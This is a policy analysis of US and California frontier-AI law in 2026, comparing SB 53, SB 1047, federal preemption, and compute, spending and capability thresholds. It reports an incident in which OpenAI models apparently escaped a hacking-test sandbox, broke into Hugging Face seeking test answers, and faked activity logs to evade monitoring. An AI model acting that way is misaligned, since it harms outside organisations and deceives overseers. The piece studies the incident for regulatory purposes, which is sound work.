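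The June 2026 draft did target laws like SB 53. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that the draft would have suspended state laws on model development while creating federal oversight. Yet according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would also have adopted a transparency framework similar to those of California and New York. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* similarly describes the FRONTIER Act as a federal version of the two state laws. Legislators wanted one set of rules instead of several, since they would hardly have copied California's approach if they were reacting against it.

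Sacks's objections are broader still, and a capability threshold would have drawn them too. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he complained of a "state regulatory frenzy". In August 2026 he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

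Opponents have organised since 2024. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms put more than $100 million into new super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The fight over SB 1047 may have helped convince donors that they needed these committees. But companies with this much money at stake would probably have organised against any law that constrained them.

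The veto also left supporters of state regulation strong enough to resist a moratorium. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites its author's earlier claim that AI safety advocates kept losing "every single major policy fight", made just after two senators had agreed on a version of the moratorium. Within 24 hours, one of them had backed out and the moratorium had failed. The vote shows that a coalition can form nine months after a defeat, from people who had little to do with the first fight. It doesn't measure support for thresholds, because many senators probably cared more about child safety or states' rights than about frontier models.

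Override matters most because it makes a bad threshold less likely to be corrected. In the earlier example of three states that each have a 50% chance of updating their threshold in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. If a federal law bars the states from acting and Congress has the same 50% chance, the chance of an update falls to 50%, and Congress is usually slower than that. A weak federal threshold is a modest risk if states remain free to do better, but with a broad override it could be worse than no federal law.

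Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its framework and asks Congress not to override state law without a rigorous federal regime. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that this position put the company at odds with President Trump. But Cimino, defending the draft bill, explains that some members of Congress are reluctant to vote for any AI law that doesn't restrain the states.

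### The political cost of waiting

In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By the following year, a powerful new model had led the same administration to start reconsidering, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The Trump administration had no statute to apply, so it improvised. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gave it first to a small group of partners. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted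 the restrictions on Fable 5, and that Anthropic had reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls that month's actions an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. It was in some ways harsher on developers than SB 1047, the bill they had fought in 2024, under which they would have known in advance which models were covered and what they had to do before release. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to halt a dangerous model quickly, but he thinks the improvised version did lasting damage to America's reputation as a technology supplier. He would prefer a formal power that companies could challenge in court soon after it was used.

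Waiting therefore has a political downside too, but an early threshold doesn't automatically avoid it. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the administration acted against Fable 5, but it made no difference because it includes no procedure for stopping a release. A federal law with a crude threshold and a clear procedure might have prevented the improvisation, but one that attached the threshold only to paperwork would not have.

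The events of 2026 also suggest that advocates of regulation don't have a fixed amount of political support to use up. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mind about SB 53 after its own models hacked Hugging Face. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included both audits and a shutdown requirement. The agencies had about two months to report back, which is little time to design such rules from scratch, but the legislature had already written and debated a version of them in that bill.

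## A test case from California in 2026

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, two OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The law's drafters had worried about this kind of behavior. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

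OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Politicians responded differently. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, blamed SB 53's thresholds and definitions. Senator Wiener said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", so the state at least had a law it could update.

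### Why SB 53 required no report

Snow may have meant either SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations or its separate test for whether an incident is serious enough to report. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| What a developer must report | Does the Hugging Face hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No; nobody has reported an injury |
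| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No; it was the right kind of event but much too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; nobody has reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

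The case for a duty to report is strongest under the rule on deception. According to Mission Local, a METR investigation found that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it did. Deciding whether the hack was reportable would require judging whether the models faked the logs to get around OpenAI's monitoring, and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

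Snow testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the faked logs. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegation is close to the wording of SB 53, but Boone describes the suit as being about public nuisance and misleading the public.

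OpenAI had to make the first judgement about whether its own incident was reportable. At the hearing, its representative, John Lindsay, said he couldn't yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" because the investigation was unfinished, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). If the hack qualified, the report was already overdue, because a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it and OpenAI had announced this one 20 days before the hearing.

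### The compute threshold wasn't the cause

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the "primary problem" was that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. She called the narrow definition of loss of control the "secondary problem". Her first point was probably about the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, since she treated the incident definition separately. Mission Local, however, took both points to be about incident reports.

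Her first point is factually doubtful, since Kumar and Manning forecast that between 3 and 11 models would exceed the 10^26 threshold by the end of 2025. Her concern was still reasonable, because Anthropic has now disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. The committee's background paper gives no compute figure for either of the OpenAI models, so it's unclear whether they were above the threshold.

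For this incident, it probably doesn't matter. Leaving aside the rule on deception, these are the possible outcomes for a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage:

| Compute used to train the model | With SB 53's definition of an incident | If the definition included every break-in by a model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No report | Report within 15 days |
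| 10^26 operations or fewer | No report | No report, though the law encourages one |

Under the existing definition, neither the amount of compute nor a better measure would make a difference. If California had waited for a perfect test of which models are dangerous and used it in place of the compute threshold, but left the rest of the law unchanged, OpenAI still wouldn't have had to report the hack.

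Legislators don't need a validated measure of danger to write a rule about a model that breaks into another company's computers. As Bauer-Kahan pointed out, the same conduct by a person is a crime.

The legislature seems to have considered a broader definition of reportable incidents. A California Senate press release from Wiener described them as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", with no mention of injuries. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That change clearly made the bill less likely to cover the hack, though the earlier wording might not have covered it either, since a press release isn't a draft statute.

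A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage avoids the usual complaint about early thresholds, that they rely on crude proxies for harm such as training compute. It measures the harm itself, so no one needs to validate it. But it gives poor early warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models break into outside systems 50 times a year, and that one break-in in 500 does a billion dollars of damage. A state that required reports only of the disasters would expect one report every ten years, while a state that required reports of all break-ins would get 50 a year and could see whether they were becoming more frequent or more serious.

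The compute threshold would start to matter if California widened the definition. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, and asked whether the state should lower SB 53's threshold. She may not have meant "frontier" in its legal sense, but if she did, a wider definition with the same compute threshold would have required OpenAI to report but would not have covered at least part of what happened at Anthropic.

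One incident can't show what share of dangerous models the 10^26 threshold catches, and the known cases are an odd sample. The public heard about this one because Hugging Face noticed it and both companies chose to publish, and Anthropic looked for its own cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that kept quiet. The hack is still good evidence that a better measure for selecting models can't make up for duties that don't cover what those models do.

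### Whether SB 1047 would have worked

Wiener bases his claim on the several ways SB 1047 could apply. He has an interest in making the claim, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Part of his claim is easy to check because the text of SB 1047 is public.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way its user hadn't requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The definition didn't require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI could have argued that the hack didn't demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but that would have been hard to argue about models that had just attacked another company unsupervised.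 The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

This assumes that SB 1047 covered the models, but its test for coverage was narrower than SB 53's because of its $100 million cost condition. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning was large enough and cost more than $10 million, according to the text on AGORA. OpenAI's newest models may well have qualified under one of these tests. But a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would have been above SB 53's threshold and outside SB 1047's main one. SB 1047, the bill Wiener prefers, therefore had a better definition of an incident but a worse threshold for finding dangerous models.

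SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack. The shutdown switch it required is useful only to someone who knows there is a problem, and in July Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did. The bill's strictest rule barred using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing.

The yearly audits might have helped more. An auditor in early 2026 could have asked how OpenAI isolated its test environment and who was monitoring it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and oblige companies to take extra precautions against losing control of their models. That is plausible, though a first audit under a new law could easily have missed a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

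The best argument for SB 1047 concerns events before July. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that same month. If OpenAI recognised either event at the time as a safety incident, SB 1047 would have required it to send the attorney general a report by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office would still have had to understand the report and act on it, but it would have had a warning that SB 53 did not require.

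The audits would also have helped investigators afterwards. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI didn't want to judge its own work and had brought in outside reviewers. But METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. A company can set such terms when it invites investigators in, but it has less room to do so in a legally required audit, depending on what the law lets the auditor see.

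### What the existing law contributed

The state received no report on the hack under SB 53, but the law could still have been useful if it made the response faster or better. The evidence that it did is mixed.

Legislators questioned both companies in public at the August hearing, within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but they would have had that opportunity without SB 53. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing, said it was already scheduled before the news broke, and its subject was cybersecurity in general.

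The statute did make the questions more specific. Bauer-Kahan could point to the clause that let the hack go unreported, and Snow had to say publicly whether the law applied. In a state with no reporting law, an official could have said that the matter was under review. The benefit was real but modest, and it came from having a written reporting duty, not from the 10^26 figure.

The state's harshest response, Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, didn't depend on SB 53 either. The suit asks a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from conduct he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit could cost the company far more than SB 53's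 maximum penalty of $1 million, but a court may take years to decide it. Public nuisance law also doesn't specify in advance what precautions a developer should take.

Because the law existed, OpenAI could also propose a specific change to it. In August the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The monitoring it wanted during training and testing would address a real failure, since OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. But unless the legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident, a developer could detect a break-in at once and still have no duty to report it to the state.

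Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The same objection would apply to OpenAI's new request if the rules reached smaller developers. SB 53's current compute threshold would exempt most of them, which the threshold's defenders say is its purpose.

### The November recommendations

The report Newsom ordered in September, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, gives more details.

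| | SB 53 (in force) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own | Developers write their own protocol, with required contents | The state sets a baseline |
| Incidents to report | Mainly those that cause injury or catastrophe | Those that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | More than under SB 53 |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours for critical incidents |
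| Independent checks | None required | Yearly audit | Testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must demonstrate this; the state can order it in an emergency |

The changes to reporting would fix the fault that the hack exposed, provided the new definition covers break-ins that injure nobody. They are the easiest changes to make, because SB 53 already gives the Office of Emergency Services a system for receiving reports. With a few lines, the legislature could add a fifth kind of incident and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A week earlier, Ziosi and colleagues had likewise listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still had to secure.

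Most of the other proposals draw more on SB 1047, which was vetoed, than on the law that passed. This weakens the argument that California needed to enact a threshold before it could improve one, since the vetoed bill also served as a draft. The report goes further than either on audits. It proposes that the state license auditors and suggests that officials might assign them to companies, because auditors who depend on a company for future work have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

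The recommendations use compute in a new way, as a measure of how much AI development is automated. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use for this automation, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Training compute can't measure automation, because two companies could each train a model with 10^26 operations while one left most of its research to AI agents and the other left very little. A disclosure rule would give the state a series of figures before anyone had to decide what level was dangerous.

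Neither the governor's summary nor the CalMatters list mentions raising, lowering or replacing the 10^26 threshold. The summary proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", which would answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. Taken literally, those standards would also cover a company that forecasts supermarket sales. Most such firms could not afford testing at every stage of training, so the bill will need some threshold for the heavier duties. The CalMatters list limits the shutdown demonstration to developers of "large AI systems", and a statute would have to define "large".

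None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the hack.

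## Options between a crude threshold and none

California's November recommendations would add much heavier duties to SB 53, apparently without changing its 10^26 threshold. But even without a validated measure, a legislature can keep the duties attached to a crude threshold light, or it can select models or developers by something other than compute.

### Heavier duties need better measures

Suppose a duty costs c for each model it covers and prevents harm worth b if the model is dangerous. If a share p of the models above the threshold are dangerous, the duty is worthwhile when

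p × b > c, or p > c / b

A false alarm wastes c, and a miss leaves harm worth b unprevented. The table applies this to four duties, with invented figures.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm (c) | Harm left unprevented by a miss (b) | Share of covered models that must be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Publish a safety plan | $500,000 | $10 million | 5% |
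| Undergo outside testing | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Halt release for six months | $400 million | $500 million | 80% |

In the earlier example with 40 new models, 12 were above the compute threshold and 6 of those were dangerous, so p was 50%. That is high enough to justify the first three duties, but halting all 12 releases would cost $4.8 billion and prevent only $3 billion of harm. When better algorithms moved four of the dangerous models below the threshold, p fell to 25%, which is still high enough to justify everything except the halt.

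The difference is not only financial. A needless test takes up the time of evaluators, who are in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. A missed notification mostly deprives the government of information, but a failure to halt a dangerous release may be irreversible if the developer publishes the weights.

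A government that needs at least 80% of the models it halts to be dangerous could reach that share by testing the models above the threshold and halting only those the test flags. Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Of the 12 models above the threshold, it would flag 4.8 dangerous ones and 0.6 harmless ones on average, so 89% of the halted models would be dangerous. After the algorithms improve, the same test would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 0.6 harmless ones, and the share would fall to 73%, which is too low. So when a compute threshold gets worse at finding dangerous models, the test's flags also become less reliable.

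If a test is too unreliable to trigger other legal duties, a law can still require developers to run it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of CyBench, a test of hacking ability. A law could require security measures from developers whose AI agents score highly on CyBench, or it could only require developers to run the test and report the scores. A flawed test would do much less damage under the second law, and the scores would help researchers find the flaws.

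Some proposed international treaties use two compute thresholds, with stricter rules above the higher one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Three of those four require licensing or monitoring above one threshold and ban training above another that is a hundred times higher. Two of the three set the thresholds at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Placing the ban at the higher threshold means it blocks fewer harmless models, but it would be accurate only if compute were strongly linked to danger, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this link is weakening. The drafters' reliance on compute is understandable, since a rule that stops training before it starts can't use test results.

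### Thresholds on the developer

Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, later suggested regulating companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording for a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's federal proposal of June 2026 includes the same figure.

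They argue that compute is getting harder to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, does the law cover the second model? Legislators could answer such questions, but the answers would be intricate and could differ from state to state.

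Another argument for placing duties on the company is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Duties on the company can cover these cases. They also avoid disputes over when an updated model counts as new, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

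A threshold on research spending would have dealt well with two events of 2026. It would have covered Anthropic even though most of the company's new models used fewer than 10^26 operations. And if Anthropic had to report every break-in by its models, that would include break-ins by models that weren't frontier models.

The weakness of a research spending threshold is that it doesn't show which of a company's models are dangerous. Suppose that 30 of the 40 new models come from companies above the threshold, including 7 of the 8 dangerous ones. The threshold's sensitivity is 88%, higher than the compute threshold's in the same example, but only 23% of the models it covers are dangerous. By the figures in the table, that percentage is high enough to justify notification, a safety plan and testing, but far too low to justify a halt.

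A spending threshold can also miss a small developer. In the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic company measures such as headcount, which can miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and capture large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting only spending on advanced AI mostly avoids the second problem, but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models.

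They worry less about companies splitting themselves up to stay below the threshold. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice.

A legislature could have adopted a spending threshold in 2023, since it required no new science. It still needs a workable definition of which spending counts. The sample wording depends partly on whether the research aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could easily dispute. However, a spending threshold avoids the objection that compute thresholds don't account for better algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference. If research becomes cheap enough for a company to build a dangerous model on much less than $1 billion a year, the spending threshold will fail in the same way as a compute threshold.

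An industry body would need a similar definition, because someone would still have to decide which companies are frontier developers. An article in Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law.

### Combining measures

The California Report sorts thresholds into four types and gives examples of each from other areas of law.

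| Type | Example from other law | Possible measure for AI | When the developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | US employers with 10 or fewer workers are exempt from some injury records | Research spending | Before training |
| Cost | US factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of an air pollutant a year, depending on the industry | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
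| Model | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a hacking test | After training |
| Impact | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra scrutiny | Number of business users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. Those who want to prevent misuse can use tests of the relevant abilities, and those worried about disruption across society can count users. The researchers say compute shouldn't be used alone and works best, if at all, as an easy first filter. They find test results and impact more promising for safety policy, but they ask which tests can be trusted and note that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

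The timing also limits which duties each type can trigger. A law can use the number of users to decide whose incident reports should be more detailed, but not which models need testing before release.

A law that combines two measures can cover only models that meet both conditions, or any model that meets at least one. Suppose, in the example with 40 models, a capability test flags 10, of which 5 are dangerous. Six of those 10 are also above the compute threshold, and 4 of the six are dangerous.

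| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models caught (of 8) | Sensitivity | Share of covered models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 12 | 6 | 75% | 50% |
| Test alone | 10 | 5 | 63% | 50% |
| Either | 16 | 7 | 88% | 44% |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 50% | 67% |

A rule that covers models meeting either condition suits light duties, for which misses matter most. A rule that requires both conditions suits burdensome duties, though in this example even the stricter rule falls short of the 80% needed for a halt.

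American legislators have mostly applied rules only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one, usually to protect small companies. Examples are SB 1047 and the heavier duties in SB 53. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also requires both. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would be exempt however much it spent. ARI expects the compute threshold to become less useful, so it would have the regulator review it on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

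The EU comes closer to covering models that meet either condition, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models the numerical criteria miss. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more explicit version for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, where meeting any one would be enough to qualify a model. This could cover a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests. They also raise the possibility of letting regulators with technical expertise grant quick exemptions, which would make the extra false alarms less burdensome.

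In 2023, a legislature could have combined a compute threshold with one for revenue or spending. Such combinations can spare start-ups, but they still miss efficient models if compute is a required condition. Adding test results as an alternative condition would fix that, but it would have been hard to choose the tests in 2023, and according to Bommasani, researchers still had no consensus on which to use in 2025. A legislature could still have required developers to run tests and report the results, as Executive Order 14110 did.

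### Describing the danger in words

A law could also set no numerical threshold and instead cover, for example, any model that its developer should reasonably expect to give substantial help with a cyberattack. This standard describes the danger directly, so better algorithms don't make it outdated, and it applies to small developers as well as large ones.

In 2023, the United States combined a definition based on capabilities with a stopgap compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered partly by their size, but mainly by whether they performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. Companies had to report based on the stopgap threshold, which was 10^26 operations of training compute.

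The main objection is that developers would judge themselves. A company that wants to avoid coverage can conclude that its model isn't dangerous enough to qualify, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that this temptation can be strong. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI policy in New York suggesting that such rules may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. When a company files nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

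This objection also applies to compute thresholds, though less strongly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. But a compute figure is a factual claim, so records or a whistleblower can expose a false one. Proving that a company's opinion of its own model was dishonest is much harder.

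Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious problem, which is that a developer will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings it under the law. The word "reasonably" helps a little, because a court can ask what a competent developer would have expected, as it does in negligence cases. A company therefore can't protect itself by refusing to run tests. But courts usually ask this after somebody has suffered harm, so verbal descriptions are better suited to liability than to duties that apply before release. They also work well for incident reports, because it takes less judgement to say whether a model broke into another company's computers than to say whether it could.

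Someone other than the developer could decide whether a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency does this under President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

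This replaces self-judgement with secrecy. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, a fairly heavy duty now depends on a measure that outsiders can't examine.

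Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A crude threshold would work reasonably well for this limited purpose, provided officials can also review models that the screen misses.

### When heavier duties may begin

These options largely settle the argument over light duties, because a legislature in 2023 could have required notification, safety plans and incident reports from companies that spent heavily on AI, without relying on compute or waiting for a validated measure. They help much less in deciding when a government may stop a release.

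The rule that heavier duties need better measures also has an exception. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four ways for the government to slow AI development. The first, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, is the heaviest duty but needs almost no measurement, and they say the government could impose it today. The second and third let development continue, with requirements on how companies use their computing power or limits on which models can do AI research. The fourth is a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors. They consider this the best option if done well, but it needs the most preparation. They describe the other three as imperfect proxies for risk.

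Their order makes sense if the harm is large enough. In the table, a halt costs $400 million and halting a dangerous model prevents $500 million of harm, so 80% of the halted models must be dangerous for the threshold to break even. If each of those halts prevented $100 billion of harm instead, the break-even share would be 0.4%, and even a poor threshold would be good enough. Lifland and colleagues are trying to prevent human extinction. Someone who expects ordinary cybercrime could accept the same estimate of a threshold's accuracy and still reasonably oppose the pause. Part of the dispute over compute thresholds is about how bad the worst outcomes could be, and changing the measure won't resolve that part.

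A government can also reduce the cost of a halt by shortening it. ARI would let senior federal officials stop a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Based on the cost in the table, a three-day halt would cost the developer about $7 million instead of $400 million. The government could therefore act on weaker evidence at first, as long as it could learn something useful in three days. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

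Legislators could write this procedure now, but it would work better for some dangers than others. Investigators can often show that a model is breaking into computers, but they would struggle to show that a model is about to help someone cause a pandemic, and better tests may not change that.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has to prove their case. Under ARI's emergency power, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, so a doubtful model would stay on the market. But ARI also says that if the adequacy of a developer's safeguards is in dispute, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved.
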